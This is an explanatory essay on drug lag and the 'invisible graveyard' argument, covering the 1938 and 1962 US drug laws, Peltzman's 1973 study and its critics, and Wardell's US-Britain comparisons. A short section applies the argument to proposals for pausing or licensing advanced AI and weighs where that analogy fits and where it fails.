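# Drug lag and the invisible graveyard as an analogy for delaying AI's medical benefits

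## The 1962 drug law and the two mistakes a regulator can make

Drug lag is the delay between when a useful medicine could have reached a country's patients and when it does. American physicians and economists began to measure it in the early 1970s, when British doctors were prescribing a number of drugs that American doctors could not yet get. They blamed a 1962 law that required companies to prove more about a drug before selling it. They argued that some patients died because of the wait, and that these deaths went uncounted because nobody could identify the patients. The economist Alex Tabarrok later described them as lying in an "invisible graveyard". Opponents of slowing or licensing artificial intelligence now make a similar argument about the cures that advanced AI might bring.

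Both arguments concern premarket approval, a rule that a product may not be sold until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates American drugs, and its powers grew in two steps, each after a disaster.

### Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and the law of 1938

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the government prosecute a maker for a false label, but only once the drug was on the market. In 1937 a manufacturer sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The mixture killed 107 people. According to Ferg and Morrow's *The Crystallization of American Drug Law* (1972), the heaviest penalty available was a fine of $26,000 for misbranding.

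The U.S. Congress responded in June 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company now had to file an application before shipping a new drug across state lines, with full reports of the tests it had run to show whether the drug was safe. If the government did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day. The cabinet secretary in charge could postpone that date in writing, but to no later than 180 days after filing. The company already bore the burden of proof, though, because the secretary had to refuse any application whose tests were inadequate or which left too little information to judge safety.

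The act did not require a company to prove that a new drug worked. Ferg and Morrow describe how the FDA partly filled this gap on its own initiative by weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, so it could allow a cancer drug with dangers that would have led it to reject an influenza drug. A harmless but useless drug could still be sold.

This was the law in force when thalidomide arrived. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had introduced it in 1957 as a sedative with supposedly no side effects, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. The FDA assigned the file to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept refusing approval while the company pressed her and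 sent more material. She was also looking into reports that the drug damaged peripheral nerves. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to severe limb malformations. The FDA estimates that the drug deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but some American women took it. Ferg and Morrow count at least 10 affected births, which they trace to pills the company had handed out for experimental purposes. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives the American total as 17.

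When Kelsey first objected to the drug, nobody had connected it with birth defects. She objected because the evidence was thin, and her demand for more happened to prevent a harm that no one was looking for. The delay also helped, but only because other countries had already approved the drug, and birth defects there revealed the danger.

### What the law of 1962 added

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mostly about prices and profits. The resulting bill had stalled when *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962. In *50 Years Ago*, an FDA anniversary article, Clarke credits the report with stirring Congress to act. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, without Kefauver's provisions on patents and licensing, and it became law on October 10, 1962. Most writers call it the Kefauver-Harris amendments,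 after the senator and Representative Oren Harris, its lead House sponsor.

The Drug Amendments of 1962 required companies to show that their drugs worked by "substantial evidence", which the act defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies on patients, by qualified experts. This standard was lower than it sounds. Ferg and Morrow quote a Senate report under which a claim backed by adequate tests should stand even if the greater weight of equally reliable evidence was against it.

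The law also ended default approval. The secretary had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and no drug could be sold without explicit approval. The article *New Rules for New Drugs* describes this as a move from premarket notification to premarket approval. Under the old rule, thalidomide would have gone on the market if an inattentive reviewer in Kelsey's place had let sixty days pass without acting on the application.

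The remaining change concerned experiments on people. Before 1962, Clarke writes, drug makers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on their patients. The amendments let the government require animal tests first, along with records and a signed promise from each investigator to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on. Investigators also had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they thought this was infeasible or against the patient's interests.

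In the 1970s, the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna argued in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the 1962 law's new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. Charles Hooper and David Henderson make the same argument in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, and they count the law itself as the larger of the two disasters. These critics have a point about proof of efficacy, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and the 1938 safety rule was enough to keep it off the market. Their argument is weaker for the rules on trials, because the American births that Ferg and Morrow describe came from loosely supervised experiments, which the new rules covered.

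### False approval and false delay

A regulator deciding whether to approve a product can make two mistakes. A false approval lets through a product that does more harm than good. A false delay rejects or holds back a product that does more good than harm. Suppose a hypothetical heart drug saves a net 1,000 lives a year if it is good, but causes a net 200 deaths a year if it has a hidden toxicity. The regulator can allow it now or hold it for a year.

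| | The drug is good | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow it now** | 1,000 lives saved | False approval: 200 people die of the drug |
| **Hold it for a year** | False delay: 1,000 people die of heart disease | 200 deaths avoided |

Let *p* be the probability that the drug is good. Allowing it saves more lives over the year than holding it when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 200 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one sixth. A regulator who wanted only to minimize deaths would therefore allow this drug on rather weak evidence. If the two numbers were swapped, the threshold would rise to five sixths. The right amount of caution depends on what is at stake on each side, so it can't be determined from a general preference for safety.

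The sum leaves out the evidence that a trial may produce during the year of waiting. It also covers only one year, on the assumption that the regulator can withdraw the drug once the toxicity shows. Klein and Tabarrok, in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, rely on that assumption when they call false approval self-correcting, because a bad drug leads to injuries, complaints and lawsuits, and eventually somebody takes it off the market. An unapproved good drug causes no event that would prompt anyone to release it.

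Statisticians call false approval a Type I error and false delay a Type II error. The columnist Walter Williams (2018) reverses the labels in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, which is one reason to prefer the plain terms.

Klein and Tabarrok explain the difference in visibility with an imaginary child, little Tommy of Saginaw, Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill Tommy, his parents know what he took, his doctor has the record, and reporters can interview the family. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never learn that the drug existed. A researcher may later estimate how many children the drug would have saved, but not which ones. Critics infer that officials will delay too much, because they are blamed for deaths caused by drugs they approve but not for deaths caused by delay.

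Victims of a harmful drug are usually easier to identify than victims of delay, but not always. Doctors could trace thalidomide's victims because the malformations were so rare. If a drug slightly raised the rate of heart attacks, its victims would be nearly as hard to identify as those of delay, since most of them could have had a heart attack anyway. Delay can also have identifiable victims. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they were not getting, and in October 1988 they demonstrated at FDA headquarters.

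### Drug lag and drug loss

False delay includes two harms, drug lag and drug loss. Drug lag is the late arrival of medicines that exist, while drug loss is the absence of medicines that no one develops because regulation makes them too expensive or too risky to pursue. Klein and Tabarrok's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* treats them as separate effects of the same testing requirements.

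Researchers can measure drug lag by comparing when different countries introduced the same drug. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites such a comparison for drugs that eventually reached both Britain and the United States. For drugs introduced between 1962 and 1965, the American launch came first by six months on average. For those introduced between 1966 and 1971, the British launch came first by 15 months. Over roughly the same period, the FDA's average review time rose from seven months to thirty. However, if every country required the same ten years of trials, the measured lag would be zero even though patients would still wait ten years.

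There are no dates to compare for drug loss. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published a study estimating how many new drugs the 1962 law had prevented. When he testified before the Senate that year, Senator Gaylord Nelson asked him to name some of the missing drugs. Peltzman answered that "'doesn't exist' means what it says, Senator," according to Daniel Klein in Econlib's *We can't point concretely to the drugs kept from becoming concrete realities*.

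Klein cites an estimate of $802 million, in 2000 dollars, for developing one approved drug. Trials cost much the same whether a disease has ten thousand sufferers or ten million, so companies drop the drugs with few buyers, and people with rare diseases lose most. It is harder to say how much of the cost is due to regulation. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes in its essay that much of the testing would go on without the FDA. Any estimate of drug loss therefore depends on a model of what companies would have done under a different law, and anyone who rejects the model can also reject the estimate.

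### Where the "invisible graveyard" comes from

The idea is older than the phrase "invisible graveyard". *Deadly Overcaution* (1990) described the victims of drug lag as politically "invisible", and Williams wrote of "invisible victims" in a 2011 column, *A Killer Agency*. The phrase appears in an August 2015 blog post by Tabarrok, which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted as *A Deadly Caution* (2015). He wrote that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, people die but "the bodies are ..." He may have used the phrase earlier in talk or in print. By 2018 Williams was defining it for newspaper readers as an established term.

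Covid made the term "invisible graveyard" popular. In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard Is Invisible No More* (2021), Tabarrok recalled that "only a few of us", mostly libertarians, had once been able to see the graveyard. He repeated a tally he had posted the month before, that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid since Pfizer asked for authorization of its vaccine. The tally includes every Covid death in that interval, even though the vaccine would have reached many of those people too late even if it had been authorized on the day Pfizer applied. Later writers, among them Pandolfi in *The Invisible Graveyard*, have widened the term to include patients whose drug nobody ever developed, which is the sense that matters for AI.

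### The same argument about AI

The argument runs as follows. Advanced AI could find treatments for cancer, dementia and perhaps ageing itself much sooner than human researchers would alone. An AI pause, meaning a deliberate delay in training or releasing the most capable systems for the sake of safety, would push those treatments back. So would a licensing regime, such as the 2026 proposals to vet models before release. People would die in the meantime whom the treatments would have saved. Nobody could name them, while everybody could name the victims of an AI accident, and so governments would tend to delay too long. The parts correspond roughly like this:

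| Drug regulation | AI |
|---|---|
| The drug | An advanced AI system, which would help to produce cures |
| The patient | For the benefit, people with diseases it might help cure; for the risk, everyone |
| The regulator | A licensing agency, a government that orders a pause, or a company that decides to wait |
| Approval | Permission to train or release the system |
| False approval | Releasing a system that does more harm than good; at worst an AI catastrophe, which kills most or all people |
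| False delay | Holding back a system that would have done more good than harm |

The analogy fits worst in the row for the patient. Someone who takes a new heart drug accepts its dangers in the hope of its benefits, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill would be third parties who never chose the system and may never have used it. A false approval on that scale also would not correct itself.

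The row for the drug leaves out a step, because an AI system is not a medicine. Somebody has to use it to find a compound, test the compound on patients and take the results to the FDA, where the rules of 1962 still apply. When Wardell and Lasagna complained of drug lag, they could point to particular drugs that British doctors were already prescribing. Opponents of an AI pause cannot point to a cure for Alzheimer's disease that is waiting for a licence, because it does not yet exist. Their case is therefore closer to drug loss than to drug lag, and they face the difficulty Peltzman had with Senator Nelson. It still resembles lag in that a temporary pause would delay the cures rather than prevent them for good. The number of deaths then depends on how soon the cures would have come without the pause and on how long the pause lasts, and a government can set only the length of the pause.

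## Peltzman's 1973 study and what its critics found wrong

Peltzman, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, circulated his study in 1972 and published it the next year in the *Journal of Political Economy* as *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments*. He estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law and put a dollar value on the missing ones. He then subtracted the money that the law had stopped patients from wasting on drugs that did not work. He concluded that the law had left patients worse off, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

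### How many drugs went missing

Peltzman's main unit was the new chemical entity, a drug whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. He counted separately the other new products, which were fresh combinations of old ingredients or copies under another brand name. These are his yearly averages for the United States:

| Years | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
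| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

New chemical entities averaged 42 a year before the law took effect and 16 a year afterward. The timing suggests that the law caused the drop, but the number might have fallen anyway, so Peltzman needed to forecast how many would have been introduced without it.

Peltzman took his approach from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who had argued that invention follows demand. On that view, if people buy more medicines, companies will develop more new ones a few years later. Peltzman measured demand by the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and by spending on doctors' services, averaging each over several years. He also included the running total of past new drugs, to allow for gradual adjustment. The economist Henry Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), reports that Peltzman's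 equation explained about 80 percent of the variation in the number of new drugs between 1948 and 1962.

Peltzman then put the figures for later years into the same equation. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, but 16 appeared, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. Economists call this a residual method because it treats whatever the equation leaves unexplained as the law's effect.

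Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law at the time. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) reports that Peltzman had found the number of American new chemical entities fell 54 percent relative to Britain's.

### What a missing drug is worth

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay.

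Suppose a group of new drugs sells for $4 a prescription. The most valuable prescription is worth $14 to its buyer, and the value falls by $1 with each additional million prescriptions. Buyers stop at 10 million, where one more prescription is worth only the $4 it costs. On a graph, the surplus is a triangle 10 million prescriptions wide and $10 high, so its area is ½ × 10 million × $10, or $50 million.

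Now suppose a law keeps some of these drugs from appearing. Demand for the group drops. The most valuable prescription is now worth $10, and buyers purchase only 6 million. The triangle shrinks to ½ × 6 million × $6, or $18 million, so buyers lose $32 million. The $16 million they save on drugs doesn't offset this loss, because the surplus was already net of the price.

The same drop in demand can also be a gain. Suppose exaggerated advertising had inflated the original demand, and the lower demand reflects what the drugs were really worth. Then buyers had been taking 10 million prescriptions when they should have stopped at 6 million. The extra 4 million cost $4 each, but their true value ran from $4 down to nothing, so buyers wasted ½ × 4 million × $4, or $8 million. A law that ended the exaggeration would save them that much.

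A fall from 10 million to 6 million prescriptions therefore means a loss of $32 million if doctors had judged the drugs correctly before the law, or a gain of $8 million if advertising had misled them. Peltzman needed evidence about which case was closer to the truth.

### Whether doctors had been buying useless drugs

Peltzman reasoned that doctors would eventually notice if a drug did not work and then prescribe it less. If advertising had fooled them on a large scale before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Peltzman tested this by comparing drugs that treated similar conditions. He used their market shares and prices to estimate demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later. He found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste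 for the law to prevent.

Peltzman checked this against expert ratings from hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reports that these ratings suggested fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective, both before and after the law. If 10 percent is right for both periods, the number of effective new drugs fell from about 38 a year to about 14, so the removal of ineffective drugs could explain only a small part of the decline.

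Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, and he counted most of the drop as a loss. Some useful drugs never reached the market. The FDA also limited what companies could claim about the drugs that did, so doctors might not learn of uses the agency had not accepted.

### The annual bill

Peltzman expected the missing drugs to raise the price of the old ones too, since these now had fewer competitors. He estimated that prices rose by 0.13 percent for every 1 percent decrease in the market share of new chemical entities. Grabowski quotes the summary that Peltzman gave in a 1974 book version of the study:

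| Effect on consumers | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Surplus lost because fewer new drugs appeared | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less money wasted on ineffective new drugs | Gain of under $100 million |
| Higher prices for existing drugs | Loss of $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

The net loss came to about 6 percent of drug sales. *Drug Regulations*, a 1973 summary of the study's first version in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gave a wider range of $250–500 million, or 5 to 10 percent of what Americans spent on drugs. This is where the comparison with a tax comes from, and Peltzman also used it in the journal article.

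This headline result is an amount of money, and converting it into a count of deaths would require further assumptions. Peltzman estimated what people would have paid for the missing drugs, which might have included a cure for a fatal disease, a sedative with fewer side effects, or a heartburn remedy that some patients preferred. The sum doesn't show how much of the loss came from each kind of drug.

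In 1976, an admiring profile of Peltzman in Reason's *Spotlight* listed among his findings a net cost of $300–400 million a year "in terms of sickness and death". The figure was the gross loss from missing drugs, before subtracting any gains, and Peltzman had derived it from prices and market shares without using any data on sickness or death.

### Two more years of testing against another thalidomide

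The annual cost estimate also leaves out any benefit from preventing another disaster like thalidomide, which the public saw as the law's purpose. Peltzman dealt with safety in a separate, more speculative calculation.

Peltzman cited evidence that the law had added at least two years to the development of a new drug. He then asked whether two more years of testing would be worthwhile if they prevented a disaster on the scale of thalidomide but also delayed an important discovery such as streptomycin, the antibiotic that made tuberculosis treatable. In Reason's account of the calculation, preventing the disaster was worth about $100 million, and delaying the discovery cost around $1 billion.

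With those values, the extra testing is worthwhile only if the disasters it would catch are at least ten times as common as the breakthroughs it would delay. Peltzman thought breakthroughs were at least as likely as disasters, so he concluded that the country would probably do better to accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to get major advances sooner.

The calculation depends heavily on the choice of examples. Tuberculosis killed so many people that a drug for it was worth far more than an ordinary new medicine. No one knew how often either kind of event would occur. Peltzman recognized this and left safety out of his annual total, which made his claim about lives much weaker than his claim about money. According to Seidman, he thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither produced large safety benefits nor delayed an extraordinary advance.

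FDA officials rejected the whole analysis because they could not put a dollar value on a human life or on a child born without limbs. Seidman replies that an analyst can leave dollars out and compare the physical harm that drugs cause with the physical harm that delay causes. But the FDA also denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug off the market, so it saw no point in that comparison either.

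### Whether the missing drugs mattered

Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, publicized the study in *Newsweek* in January 1973 and suggested that the country might do without the FDA. In February and March, Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee held five days of hearings, which the subcommittee's staff saw as a chance to refute the law's critics. Nelson pressed Peltzman at these hearings to name a missing drug.

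In the FDA's main reply to Peltzman, officials testified that the number of "truly important" new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, and that almost all of the decline in new drugs was among those that added little to what doctors already had. If they were right, most of the surplus Peltzman counted as lost had not been lost.

Deciding which drugs were important was difficult. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list did show a significant decline. Grabowski compared four lists that FDA officials had produced between 1971 and 1974. For drugs introduced in 1959, one list contained 21 important advances and another contained four. He also used Peltzman's market share figures, in which each new chemical entity accounted, on average, for about 0.1 percent of all prescriptions both before and after the law. If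 the law had mainly removed marginal drugs, the average share of the remaining ones should have risen.

That is reasonable evidence against the FDA's claim, though market share is a poor measure of medical importance. A drug that saves everyone with a rare disease may have far fewer buyers than a slightly more convenient tranquilizer.

James Jondrow, in a 1972 dissertation at the University of Wisconsin, reached the opposite conclusion from Peltzman's, estimating that the law's benefits to consumers were 2.24 times its costs. Both found similar rates of ineffective drug use before 1962, and both found that the law had raised drug prices only a little. Their conclusions differed because Jondrow left out the loss from useful drugs that never appeared, which was by far the largest item in Peltzman's calculation.

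### Whether a doctor's prescription shows what a drug is worth

Consumer surplus is designed for people who choose and pay for things themselves. But a doctor chooses a patient's prescription drugs, and an insurer or a government program may pay part of the price. Doctors therefore have less reason to consider the cost, and purchases may not reflect what a drug is worth to the patient. Grabowski thought this distorted Peltzman's estimates of gains and losses in the same direction, making both less certain without necessarily changing which was larger.

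A more serious problem is that doctors may not be able to tell whether a drug works. Seidman points out that without a large controlled experiment, doctors generally learn little from experience, and that they rely heavily on the manufacturer for information. Many patients get better on their own, and others feel better because they have taken something. If doctors could not recognize a useless drug after four years, demand for it would stay steady, and Peltzman's test would have shown no waste even if there had been a great deal.

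Nelson pressed this point at the hearings, asking Peltzman whether he thought market demand determined a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but argued that a drug that was a real advance ought to sell more than the average drug. Nelson then gave the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it.

Some evidence supported Peltzman. His expert ratings did not depend on what doctors bought, and they too showed few ineffective drugs. Mulligan also reports that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective lost market share after their launch, so doctors were learning something. Those drugs made up a somewhat larger share of sales after the law than before it, which counts against the claim that the law cleared out useless medicines. But these ratings were expert opinion, which the law's supporters distrusted. They wanted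 controlled trials because the judgment of experienced doctors had so often been wrong.

Some of those supporters defended the law by arguing that doctors prescribed badly. One congressional staff member told Seidman that each new drug was "another weapon in their hands". Seidman calls this a peculiar defense because it is a reason to regulate medical practice, which the 1962 law left almost untouched.

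### McGuire, Nelson and Spavins on the demand estimates

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by McGuire, the economist Richard Nelson and Spavins, criticized the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1975. The journal also printed a reply from Peltzman. According to Grabowski's summary of the exchange, the critics objected to drawing conclusions about individual doctors from total demand. Peltzman had assumed that uncertainty about a new drug would lead doctors to prescribe too much of it at first, but some might instead be cautious and prescribe too little.

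Suppose two groups of doctors should each write 50 prescriptions for a new drug. The trusting group writes 80, and the cautious group writes 20. Four years later both groups have corrected their mistakes, and each writes 50. Total demand is 100 both times, so a test based on the total finds no mistakes. But at the start 30 patients were taking a drug they should not have had, and another 30 were going without one they needed. If reliable evidence from the FDA had corrected both errors from the first day, patients would have gained, but Peltzman's estimate would not have counted that gain.

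Peltzman accepted the criticism in principle but argued that in practice it did not bias his central finding, because the law's costs were so much larger than its benefits. His reply is fair but limited. The waste he could measure was worth less than $100 million a year, so the hidden waste would have to be several times larger to cancel a net loss of $250–350 million. The critics had shown that hidden waste could exist, but not that it was that large.

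Grabowski agreed that the valuation mattered less than the facts that went into it. He thought almost any way of valuing new drugs would show a net loss if most drugs before 1962 were effective and the law had cut the number of new ones by more than half. The remaining question was whether the law had caused the decline.

### Whether there was less left to discover

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner from 1973, thought new drugs had become rarer because researchers had used up the ideas behind the antibiotics, tranquilizers, diuretics and blood pressure drugs of the 1940s and 1950s. In his view, the diseases that remained were the ones scientists understood least, and medicine would stay on a plateau until basic research provided something new. He pointed out that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply.

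Peltzman's method could not rule out a shortage of promising ideas as a cause of the decline in new drugs. His forecast depended on the demand for medicines and did not measure how many such ideas remained. His running total of past drugs might have picked up some of the effect, but he had included it for another purpose. If good ideas ran short at about the time the law came in, the shortage would add to the gap between his forecast and the actual number of new drugs, and he would attribute it to the law.

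The residual could also include the effects of other changes. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. He thought the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly suggested that advances in toxicology would have led companies to run longer and costlier safety tests anyway, to protect themselves from lawsuits.

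Critics of the depletion theory noted that the American government was spending heavily on basic medical research, which should have replenished the supply of ideas. They also doubted that the foreign figures proved much, because European countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. American companies also sold a large share of the drugs there, so a law that reduced American discoveries would soon reduce the number of new drugs abroad as well.

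The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effects of depletion and regulation in 1972. He related the number of new drugs to what companies had spent on research about five years earlier. He measured depletion by the average number of drugs introduced in earlier years, reasoning that each discovery left fewer to make. He found that both depletion and the law had reduced the number of drugs per research dollar. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of depletion in his equation almost disappeared. They concluded that his measure was unreliable and looked for a better one in Britain.

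### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues reasoned that a shortage of scientific ideas, better safety tests and the fear of another thalidomide would affect every country with a modern drug industry. Britain had a strong research industry, and thalidomide had been sold there, but until 1971 it did not require companies to prove that a drug worked. If research became less productive in both Britain and the United States, the British decline would roughly measure the effect of these shared causes, and any extra American decline could be due to the law.

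They measured productivity as the number of new drugs for each dollar of research spending about five years earlier. To limit the influence of American companies on the British figures, they counted for each country only the drugs that laboratories there had discovered. These are the numbers of new drugs per million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars:

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
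| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Because it fell in Britain too, something other than the American law had evidently made drug discovery harder. But the American decline was twice as steep, and much of it came abruptly after 1962, while the British decline was gradual.

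They then ran a regression to separate the two effects. British productivity had fallen by about 15 percent a year during the 1960s, and they assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the law, so they attributed only the additional American drop to regulation. In several versions of the calculation, regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which they put at more than one-third of the total rise in cost per drug. On a logarithmic scale, which suits causes that multiply, 1.8 is a third of a sixfold increase and 2.3 is nearly half.

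The researchers chose assumptions meant to understate the effect of regulation. Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. Regulation therefore probably caused some of the British decline, but the researchers attributed all of it to depletion and other causes. When they estimated the underlying trend from the American data, it was about 9 percent a year instead of 15, which would have attributed more of the American decline to regulation.

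Their evidence also has weaknesses that work the other way. They had British figures for only two years before the American law, so an unusual year or two could distort the comparison. The last row of the table extends the comparison to 1970–74, by which time productivity had fallen eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain, so most of the difference is gone. They suggest that Britain's own efficacy rule, which took effect in 1971, caused its late drop. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if Britain had been running out of ideas a few years behind the United States.

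A rough calculation based on the British comparison reduces Peltzman's estimate of the law's net loss. If the law caused only a third of the losses he attributed to it, but patients still got the full $100 million benefit from avoiding ineffective drugs, the annual loss would be $100–133 million from missing drugs and about $17 million from higher prices, leaving a net loss of $17–50 million. If the law caused half of the losses, the net loss would be $75–125 million a year.

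These figures are only a rough guide, because they measure the law's share of the rise in cost per drug, not its share of the missing drugs. Its share of the missing drugs could be larger, since higher costs also discourage companies from doing research at all. Even so, Peltzman's claim that the law did more harm than good is much weaker if other causes produced most of the decline.

### Which part of regulation was to blame

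Even a perfect estimate of regulation's effect would not have settled what Congress should do. Peltzman recommended returning to the pre-1962 rules. Grabowski objected that Peltzman's method measured the combined effect of every change in drug regulation after that year and could not separate them. The 1962 law required proof of efficacy, but it also gave the FDA control over human trials, which Grabowski considered in many ways the sharper break with the past. FDA reviewers had also become more cautious, and might have done so after thalidomide without any new law. If their caution caused much of the drop in new drugs, repealing the law would reverse only part of it.

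The study was still influential. The 1975 *Economic Report of the President*, the White House's annual survey of the economy, cited it to argue that existing drug laws imposed significant costs. Around the same time, an economist on the staff of a federal panel reviewing the FDA concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment about the law's overall effect on consumers.

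## The case that regulatory caution kills patients

Peltzman had to estimate how many drugs would have existed under a different law. William Wardell, who taught pharmacology and medicine at the University of Rochester, instead listed existing drugs and checked when doctors in each country could prescribe them, in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). His comparison gave the critics evidence about patients, while Peltzman had mostly had prices and market shares.

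### Drugs that Britain had and America lacked

Wardell found 180 new drugs, in nine areas of medicine, that went on sale in at least one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971. Fourteen reached both countries in the same year. The others divided as follows:

| | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale in both countries by the end of 1971 | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
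| Drugs on sale in only one country by then | 77 | 21 |

The gap was clearest for heart, lung and digestive drugs, while the two countries were about level on cancer drugs. Even drugs invented in the United States arrived there late. Wardell pointed out in his 1979 article *Rx* that the United States was the 15th country to get indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug from an American company. It was the 51st to get the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to get co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial.

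Having more drugs available doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, so Wardell and Lasagna asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen if they lost certain drugs. The specialists expected that without beta-blockers, two-thirds of the patients taking them for angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) would have worse pain control and a fifth would have a worse outlook. They expected losing co-trimoxazole to make no difference for more than half of the kidney patients taking it. The doctors had chosen the drugs themselves, and Wardell and Lasagna warned readers to treat these impressions cautiously.

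They also surveyed doctors in Rochester about twelve drugs, most of them unavailable in America. The average respondent had heard of 1.6. Only six of 45 relevant specialists knew of salbutamol, which British specialists by then preferred to every other asthma drug of its type. Critics claimed that patients did not know what they were missing, and evidently many of their doctors did not know either.

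Wardell and Lasagna found that the side effects of Britain's extra drugs had done a little harm. The drugs that British companies later withdrew had done small harm compared with familiar older ones, and in a North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, new or recent drugs accounted for only two of 27 deaths from drug reactions. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that America had lost more than it gained by its caution. Some of the lag may have had commercial causes, since companies choose where to launch first, but it lasted a long time. *The drug lag*, a 1989 update by Kaitin and colleagues, put the average British lead at 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87.

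Wardell and Lasagna made one estimate of how many deaths a drug delay had caused. An overdose of the older sleeping pills could easily kill, and the newer benzodiazepines were much safer. Britain approved a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, nitrazepam, five years before America had any. American records for two of those years showed 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills, or roughly 3,700 over five years at that rate. In New Zealand nitrazepam had taken over a third of the market, so they estimated that a third of the American deaths, about 1,200, were preventable. An encyclopedia entry at Econlib repeats the 3,700 figure but omits the reduction to a third.

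### The beta-blocker delay

The critics' best-known example is the beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Britain approves propranolol, the first widely used beta-blocker |
| 1968 | The FDA approves propranolol for certain irregular heart rhythms and two rarer conditions |
| 1973 or 1974 | The FDA approves propranolol for angina |
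| 1974 | Early clinical evidence suggests that beta-blockers prevent second heart attacks |
| Spring 1981 | Researchers publish a trial of timolol, another beta-blocker, in heart attack survivors |
| November 1981 | The FDA approves timolol to prevent second heart attacks |

In 1975 the FDA had still not approved propranolol for high blood pressure, although American textbooks already described that use. Klein and Tabarrok give 1978 as the approval date for both angina and high blood pressure, but the angina approval came earlier. Part of the delay came from a suspicion that some beta-blockers caused tumors in animals, which led the FDA to require long animal studies before allowing wider use.

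In his 1979 article, Wardell estimated that the beta-blocker practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally on heart attack patients. But Gieringer (1985) reports in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that practolol had led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, about 100 of them severe, and that doctors recognized its side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. Wardell knew about this toxicity and thought that patients at high risk of a fatal heart attack would gladly accept it.

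The 1981 trial made the case much stronger, because it showed that timolol reduced deaths from second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year. Gieringer multiplied that range by the seven months between publication and approval and got 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. When he counted the delay from the first clinical evidence in 1974, it came to seven years and 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. He noted that this was several times the casualties from thalidomide and the other major drug disasters.

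### How to work out the toll of a delay

All of these estimates are versions of one formula:

*deaths from delay = eligible patients × deaths averted per patient-year × uptake × years of delay*

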